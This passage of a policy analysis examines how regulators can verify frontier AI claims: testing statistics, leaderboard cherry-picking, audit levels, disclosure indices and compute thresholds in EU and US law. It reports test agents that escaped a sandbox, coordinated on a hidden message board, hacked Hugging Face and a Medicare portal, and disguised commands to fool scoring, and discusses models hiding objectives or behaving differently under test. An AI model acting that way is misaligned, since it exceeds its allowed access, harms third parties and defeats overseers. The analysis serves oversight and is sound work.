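An evaluation's setting includes the instructions, the tools available to the model and any filters on its inputs and outputs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changing a filter or adding a tool can make an earlier result misleading, even if the weights stay the same. The regulator also has to know that the released model is the one that was tested. A cryptographic commitment to the weights can establish this, but it can't show that the filters and tools are the same.

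### One success and many failures

If a model writes a program that breaks into a computer, and the tester confirms that the program works, the model has that ability. Failed attempts never prove that a model lacks the ability, because clearer instructions, better tools or some fine-tuning might have led to success.

A developer with a dangerous model can test it half-heartedly and disclose only the tasks it failed. A regulator that wants to restrict only dangerous models therefore needs to control the tests itself or have another source of evidence.

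### How much a clean record rules out

Failed attempts at something dangerous can still show that success is rare. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that all n answers are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If testers see no unsafe answers in n trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

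| Trials without an unsafe answer | Upper limit on the rate | Unsafe answers this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The limit for an AI model likewise applies only to the conditions tested. A thousand rewordings of one request are not a thousand independent trials, and ordinary requests reveal little about what a determined attacker could achieve.

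Asking each question only once can also miss failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated identical prompts and found failures in about 5.5% of responses, even at the setting meant to make answers least random. The estimated failure rate was close to zero with only a few repetitions.

Evaluation results also depend on how failure is defined. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. A developer that chose the definition after seeing the results could make either model look better.

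Testers can sometimes predict rare failures before seeing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely the model is to produce a harmful output for each test question, even if that probability is tiny. It then extrapolates to the highest probability likely among the far larger number of questions users will ask. The method needs far fewer tests, but it assumes that the test questions resemble those of real users.

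A regulator may want to know both how often a model fails and whether it is trustworthy. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A coding assistant has a 50% chance of being malicious, and a malicious one inserts a security flaw in 1% of its programs. If 1,000 test programs contain no flaws, the odds that the assistant is malicious fall below 1 in 20,000.

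That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 1%. If a malicious assistant inserted a flaw in only one program in 10,000, the same clean record would reduce the probability that it was malicious from 50% to 47.5%. The calculation also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use, but Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave more safely in them.

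### Claims about hidden objectives

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some safety claims cannot be verified by any behavioural test. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same record as a model that never had one, so no procedure based on that record alone can distinguish them.

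Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability or that its bias is within certain limits. They object to using the same tests to establish that a model has no hidden objective, would not deceive its users or could not cause a catastrophe. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and concluded that many assume deeper access to models than independent testers normally get.

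One reply is that regulators do not need certainty. Developers can write a safety case, a structured argument from test results and other evidence that a system is safe enough. Aircraft makers and medical device companies already do this. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than how AI models fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can encounter.

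A safety case can also avoid the question of whether a model has hidden objectives by arguing that the safeguards would prevent serious harm even if it did. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to permit a particular use. But the argument holds only while the safeguards work, and it gives little assurance if someone steals the model's weights.

Another reply is to give testers deeper access. Apollo Research asks for the model's unedited reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, permission to fine-tune the model, and its activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer). Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

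Even this accuracy would leave a regulator with many false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a million answers would produce about 970 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. A probe can also miss a kind of deception absent from its training data, so a clean result does not prove that a model is honest.

Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose to combine three kinds of internal evidence for a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons:

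- a probe that detects when a request calls for refusal;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones produce the refusal;
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent body would set the pass marks in advance, and a verifier would repeat the tests in secure hardware and publish the results, pass or fail. They think probes and smaller-scale versions of the second experiment are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests is not feasible now for the largest models. They acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce convincing internal evidence. If the method proves unreliable, they think governments should demand narrower claims.

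*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar limit for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who cannot publish sensitive tests would show them to reviewers in confidence. If they could not do that either, they could still describe their results but not use them to claim that a model was below a danger threshold. A regulator that adopted this rule would remove much of the benefit of withholding the details.

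### Reporting the best result

A developer can also mislead with accurate results by running many tests and reporting only the best. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 3% of the time. It has about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 trials. If the developer runs 20 such sets of trials, it has a 62% chance of getting at least one set with no unsafe answers. If it reports only that set, it could appear to have shown with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%.

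The best-documented case of this kind of selection involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard since renamed LMArena and then Arena. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Developers could withdraw variants without publishing their scores.

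Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because each score includes some luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n scores exceeds the true score by σ × dₙ on average, where dₙ grows slowly with n. Margins of error in Singh and colleagues' experiment were typically about ±20 points, so σ was about 10.

| Identical variants tested | dₙ | Average excess of the best score |
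|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard, where they scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

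Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer that picks the highest score benefits from this noise. Arena also estimated that the advantage was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in. The formula gives the same figure if the margin of error is about ±10, so the disagreement is partly about how many votes each variant receives.

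New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. Arena regards this as a benefit, since testing helps developers find and release their best model. But Meta first submitted a heavily modified version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had not released. When Arena tested the released version, it ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

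Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena (2025) instead decided that if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct for luck, but LMArena still sends the results for unreleased models only to their developers, so the public does not learn how the rejected variants performed.

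A regulator could remove the effect of luck by making the developer commit to one set of weights and then running new tests. It would also need the results for rejected variants to learn what else the developer had built. For tests of dangerous abilities, the developer has the opposite incentive and would report the variant or attempt with the lowest score.

### Staking money on compliance

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proposes to use what providers know about their own models by making them risk money on test results. A provider pays a fee, C, to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn for each possible set of test results, up to a maximum of R. The regulator offers only licences on which a non-compliant provider would, on average, earn no more than the fee.

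Suppose the fee is $15 million and the maximum payout is $250 million. The simplest licence pays the maximum if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. The regulator must make the test strict enough that a non-compliant model passes at most 15/250, or 6%, of the time. A non-compliant provider then expects to earn no more than the $15 million fee, so it has no reason to enter. A compliant provider with an 80% chance of passing expects to earn $200 million before the fee.

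A licence can also change in value with each result. If the rule requires more than 90% of answers to be safe, a permitted licence might start at $15 million, then grow by 5% after each safe answer and shrink by 45% after each unsafe one. If each answer has exactly a 90% chance of being safe, the expected change is zero. After 100 answers, the licence would be worth about $78 million if 95 were safe, and about $120,000 if 85 were.

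The paper proves that such a scheme can deter every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a model must score above 70% on each of two tasks. Model A scores 90% and 60%, and model B scores 60% and 90%, so neither complies. A provider that randomly sends half its users to each model would average 75% on each task and meet the standard.

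The regulator cannot solve this by adjusting the licences. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn, so any licence that makes the mixture profitable also makes at least one of A and B profitable. But a single model that scored 75% on both tasks would comply with the standard and produce the same test results as the mixture, so deterring A and B would also deter that model. The regulator could avoid this problem by setting a standard for the average score, but a good result on one task could then make up for a bad one on the other.

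The test of the scheme used two image classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water. The non-compliant classifier often relied on the background, while the compliant one did so less. After a setup phase of 300 images, the compliant provider's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the non-compliant provider did not recover its fee of 15. Most of the difference came from unusual images, such as waterbirds on land.

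The scheme has not been tried on a frontier model. It assumes that providers know whether they comply and care only about expected profit. A company might still enter the market at a loss to gain share, or benefit from using the model internally. Staking money also doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to detect rare failures. If the rule allowed one catastrophic failure in a million uses, the regulator would still need millions of trials to tell compliant models from noncompliant ones.

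### Tests the developer cannot predict

Developers who know the test in advance can train for it and neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. It proves that a fixed, published set of tests cannot guarantee the best result, because the developer has no incentive to improve on tasks outside the set.

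The evaluator can do better by keeping its tasks secret and drawing one at random. The developer then prepares for every task it thinks might come up, including some the evaluator has never thought of. The outcome is better when the developer's expectations are closer to what society needs.

But the secret wears off. Suppose there are N possible tasks, and the evaluator reveals k of them in each of t rounds. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the loss from its learning to predict the tests is at most

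4B × kt/(kt + N),

where B is the largest difference that two models could show on any task. With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed per round, this limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. With one task per round, it reaches only 11%, but scores based on a single task are much noisier.

Evaluators can counter this by adding tasks to cover newly discovered gaps. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds using data from 48 AI models on the question set MMLU-Pro. The loss kept growing without such updates, but with them it rose at first and then fell. The worst policy was to publish many tasks and rarely update them, which they say is how many benchmarks work.

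Updating may be slow, since the benchmark collection HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Secret tests are also harder for the public to check. They would be most useful to a regulator for testing qualities that the developer wants to demonstrate, such as reliably refusing dangerous requests. They would also make it harder for a developer to remove only the dangerous abilities that the test measures. However, if developers could take a secret test repeatedly and report only their best score, selection would again be a problem.

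### Levels of assurance

A regulator may rely on outside auditors to run tests and investigate what the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much an audit establishes. Each level requires more access than the one below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled testing; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
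| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Versions without safeguards; some internal model data; samples of logs; computing records; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights and internal workings of all models; detailed compute accounting; any system, decision or relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties |
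| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; training data; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | New methods of evasion; compromised chip supply chains |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, so they rely heavily on claims it could make even if they were false. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own evaluations, which can expose selective reporting. They would need AAL-3 to say that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size, and that conclusion depends on compute accounting, which is not yet reliable.

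Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

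An audit of one model can be accurate and still give a false impression of the company. Developers keep many versions, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for audits that examine only the most visible or best-behaved system. They therefore want audits to cover the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

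They recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do, and that there be a fair process for settling disputes. This applies the skeptical belief of disclosure theory. To find records they would not know to ask for, auditors at the highest levels would also take random samples of logs, compare public documents with private ones, and offer employees protected channels and rewards for reporting what the company left out.

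## What developers have disclosed and withheld in practice

Until thorough audits become common, outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the fullest count of these disclosures. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items covering the resources used to build each company's main model, the model itself and its use after release.

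Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its score or publish more information.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, in which only nine items stayed the same, and the addition of four new companies. But companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%.

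Some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs reported using 6×10^23 operations for training in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford University (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documentation so late that British lawmakers asked about it.

### Which facts about training companies publish

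Training data and compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about. The table shows the share of items that selected companies satisfied.

| Company | How it acquired data | Size and make-up of data | Computing | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% | 20% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% | 20% |
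| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 32% |

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published how much computing their final training run used, or the total including experiments. Nine companies named their computing provider, and five gave the size of their training data. No item covers the number of training runs, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing it.

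The final training run can be a small share of a model's cost, as IBM's figures also show. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which $2 million was for the final pre-training run. The rest went to data processing, searches for good settings, and post-training, including related experiments.

More recent evidence suggests little has changed for the largest models. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, is an estimate. Developers that publish their models' weights also keep much of the training private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable releases of this kind included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

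Wan and colleagues note that developers reveal least about the models thought to have used the most computing. Disclosure theory predicts this pattern if developers want their runs to look small. AI21, for example, once disclosed a figure, which was less than a hundredth of 10^26 operations. But trade secrecy would produce the same pattern, because details of the largest runs are worth the most to competitors.

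Companies earn credit on the index for a clear statement, whether or not they back it with records. IBM's perfect score for computing therefore shows that IBM answered every question, but a regulator would still need evidence that the answers were true.

Companies are also selective about test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their model's abilities at release, but only four published results for its risks. Wan and colleagues note that good ability scores help to sell a model, while risk findings could encourage lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the four, although they disclosed almost nothing about their computing. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to interpret the scores.

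Outsiders can rarely fill these gaps by repeating the work. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and report that it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Developers also know which safety problems arose during development and have internal models more capable than their public ones. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) argues that access to a model and its data would not be enough, because outsiders also lack the expertise, computing and tools to analyse them.

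### Data summaries in California

A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers the sources and purpose of the data, the number of data points, any use of synthetic data, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted work. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three weaknesses in such laws.

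The facts that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose may not serve the law's purpose. A developer can state in its summary that the data include copyrighted books without disclosing whether they include a particular author's. To find out, she would need at least a search tool that showed whether a given book was in the data, which the law does not require.

It is also hard to check whether a summary is accurate. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and its answers don't show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid for it. As with the memorisation tests, researchers can look only for undeclared datasets they already suspect were used. Shen and colleagues expect that challenges may have to come from data workers, suppliers or customers who know that a summary is wrong. Counting the companies that have posted summaries would therefore not show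 how many have met the duty to be accurate.

Finally, an accurate summary may change nothing if developers carry on as before and the public cannot use the information.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in August in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped through a server that supplied them with software packages, then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

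| Date | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the package server, and shut it down |
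| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and recognises the link |
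| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

If this account is right, OpenAI had evidence of the attack for a week without recognising it. A duty to report attacks on other companies would not have led to a report before 20 July. Records from Hugging Face, the victim, helped to settle the matter, because the company had already replaced two of the stolen credentials and its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's package server.

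OpenAI did know about some of the earlier events. By 5 July, it knew that agents had taken over one of its servers, and the next day it told the software's maker about the vulnerability they had used. A duty to report escapes within a developer's own systems could have applied at that point. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood the significance of the message board, although other staff had seen it. Economic models treat a developer as a single actor that knows its own situation, but in a large company one team may have information that another needs.

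### What independent investigators could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, the researchers worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

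OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's internal investigation. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and when.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. When they pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set, which a reader with only the published report could not have requested.

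Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

The investigation also found that in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by making one command look like another. The changes were small, and the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system. But a developer could have unknowingly given these partly false records to a regulator, so logs of an agent's actions count as hard evidence only if the agent cannot alter them.

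OpenAI certainly had the instructions its researchers gave the agents, but its report omits them. Forlini (2026) notes this omission in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and adds that Hugging Face's report included code and other technical evidence, while OpenAI's contained no code. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the instructions. Without them, it is harder to judge how far they encouraged the agents' behaviour, though OpenAI may have thought them unimportant.

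In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Given the timing, they may have searched their records because of OpenAI's experience, or they may have already known and decided that it was now easier to speak.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

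The delay alone does not show whether OpenAI withheld the news. The company might have found the breach in September while searching old logs, or found it much earlier and waited. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). OpenAI could have found these cases together in a search of old logs, or staff could have already known about them before the company decided to release them.

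To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI first detected the breach and when someone understood what it was. Security alerts, staff messages and records of who opened the agent's logs could establish both dates. If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that searches its logs less often has less to report. Even a careful developer may miss a deadline that runs from the breach itself. Requiring developers to search their logs at regular intervals would reduce both problems.

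### The training pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It describes the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. To confirm the pause, an outsider would have needed proof that certain training did not take place, which requires the same kind of evidence as showing that computing stayed under a limit.

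In 11 days, the example cluster of about 104,000 H800 chips could perform 2.4×10^25 operations, nearly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. Monitoring the cluster's power use would not have confirmed the pause, because the pause covered only OpenAI's most capable models. A meter might have shown that some training was going on, but not which model was being trained.

OpenAI could have published a hash of each affected model's weights when the pause began. Producing matching weights on 1 October would have shown that it still had the old version, but it could have trained a copy in the meantime. Proving that training had paused would require accounting for the compute used during those 11 days, and someone would have had to collect much of that evidence at the time. An investigator arriving in November could have examined the remaining logs and interviewed staff.

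The announcement is still some evidence that OpenAI paused training, because employees who worked on these models would probably have noticed if it hadn't and could have exposed a false claim. OpenAI's stated reason for the pause, that it had failed to contain its own model, is easier to believe than the pause itself, because a company has little to gain by inventing such a failure.

### Telling missing evidence from withheld evidence

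As in Dye's model, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites Microsoft's failure to publish a report on this as an example of selective disclosure. But without access to Microsoft's files, outsiders cannot tell how much the company learned about the cause.

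The press has reported many deals to license training data from publishers, but only IBM disclosed its licensed sources in the 2025 index. A company knows which publishers it has paid, so those that licensed data and did not name the sources were withholding information they had.

Asking companies directly can also lead them to disclose more. In the 2024 index, researchers asked companies to complete their own reports for the first time, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items. They probably already had much of this information.

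Companies also earn credit in the 2025 index if they say they lack a figure and name the party that has it. For example, a developer that rents its computing power can say that only the cloud provider knows how much energy a run used. A regulator then knows to ask the provider.

Requiring developers to keep logs and publish their hashes would make it harder for them to claim that they never had a record. But in July, OpenAI already had records that pointed to the attack, and no one had examined them and recognised what they meant.

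*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) warns that some developers may avoid rigorous safety tests if the law requires them to disclose the results. A regulator that wants the results therefore has to require the tests as well.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some facts private. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, explain that disclosing a change in how a company allocates its computing power could alert rivals to a new training run long before release, and might push them to speed up their own work. A detailed description of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them.

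Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and any developer facing similar claims also has a legal reason to say little about its data. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may need to protect their intellectual property and the security of their models, but note that silence can also conceal the use of unlicensed data. An outsider cannot tell from the silence alone which reason a company has.

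Wan and colleagues argue that these pressures only partly explain why developers withhold information, since IBM disclosed every item about the resources behind its model. Full disclosure is therefore possible, but IBM's example does not show how much it would harm a company competing to build the most capable model.

Security concerns do not rule out all disclosure. Eight of the 13 companies described how they prevent theft of their models' weights. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

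Most of these objections concern publication and are weaker if only a regulator sees the evidence. A leak could still harm the developer, and the regulator might act on what it learns. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality cannot remove this last risk, but argue that developers benefit from finding problems before they become serious incidents.

### Models that never reach the public

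Public documents usually describe released products. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose separate disclosures about models that companies use for important internal work, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models. Their questions fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how the model compares with public versions, how it scores on selected tests, and what share of the computing for running models goes to internal ones.
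- **Use:** which tasks it performs, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to make the model evade that monitoring.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Under one proposal, developers would publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. They would report test scores after each major internal update, or at least every 90 days. Some information could become public after a short delay, once it was less useful to competitors.

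Most of the answers would be statements that a regulator would need logs or access to check. The question about evading safeguards is especially useful because it covers what the company has tried as well as what it has installed. In June 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it monitored its research systems, since an alert had led staff to the agents' message board. That answer would not have revealed that the agents could take over a server and reach the internet. Outside testers can look for such weaknesses directly. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

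## What current laws ask regulators to decide, and what must be proved

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require some disclosure from frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. The US has no comparable federal statute. The federal government invites developers to submit new models for review, but in June 2026 it also used export controls against two models already on sale.

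### The EU's size threshold

The AI Act places stricter duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious, widespread harm. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

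The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing this line or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of this provision, also requires the developer to send information demonstrating that it has crossed the line or will. The notification must include the estimated amount of computing and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers can notify early because they allocate computing to a large run well in advance, according to the passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

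In exceptional cases, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the stricter duties apply unless it can substantiate this. Placing the burden of proof on the developer suits a regulator when developers choose which evidence to disclose. Clean test results alone, however, cannot prove that a model is safe.

A developer that never notifies the Commission avoids the stricter duties until the Commission learns about the model and designates it, so the Commission needs outside evidence of the model's size. It has some for the very largest models. Even if Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4×10^26 operations for GPT-6 Astra were 31 times too high, the true figure would be about 3×10^25, three times the EU threshold. With a possible error that large, it would be unclear whether the model had crossed a threshold of 10^26. A low threshold therefore makes the largest runs easier to identify,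 and the difficult cases are models close to the threshold.

However, a low threshold also covers more models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may struggle with the extra work. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

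### How the laws count training compute

The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds both apply to each model separately. A developer could therefore train ten models with 0.9×10^26 operations each without any of them reaching the 10^26 threshold. But counting each model separately makes proof easier, because a complete training transcript can cover one model, whereas a company-wide total would require accounting for all of the company's compute.

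The laws differ in what they count beyond the main training run. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data.

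Suppose a developer used 0.7×10^26 operations for pre-training, 0.2×10^26 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 0.3×10^26 to generate synthetic data. The EU method counts all three, for a total of 1.2×10^26. The items New York names come to 0.9×10^26, just under its threshold of 10^26. New York's list might not be exhaustive, so a court could count the synthetic data too. A transcript of the training would not establish the total either way, because the computing that produced the synthetic data happened elsewhere.

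Distillation raises the same difficulty. Under the EU guidelines, as Technology's Legal Edge describes them, a distilled model's compute count includes the compute used for the original model. This closes a loophole, but if another company trained the original, that company holds the evidence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Few developers publish their models' training compute, which is needed to calculate that threshold.

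### Incomplete answers in Europe

The Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 91* requires each request to specify the information needed, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company remains responsible for an incomplete answer even if its lawyers supplied it.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to providers that intentionally or negligently supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The official text contains no lower maximum for ignoring a request, although Christoph gives one of 1%.

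This rule deals with selective disclosure more directly than the others considered here, because a developer can break it without making a false statement. But the Commission still has to discover the omission. If it asks for every test of hacking ability and receives 12 genuine reports out of 20, those 12 may not reveal that the other eight exist. A vague request also makes it easier for a developer to argue that its answer was complete.

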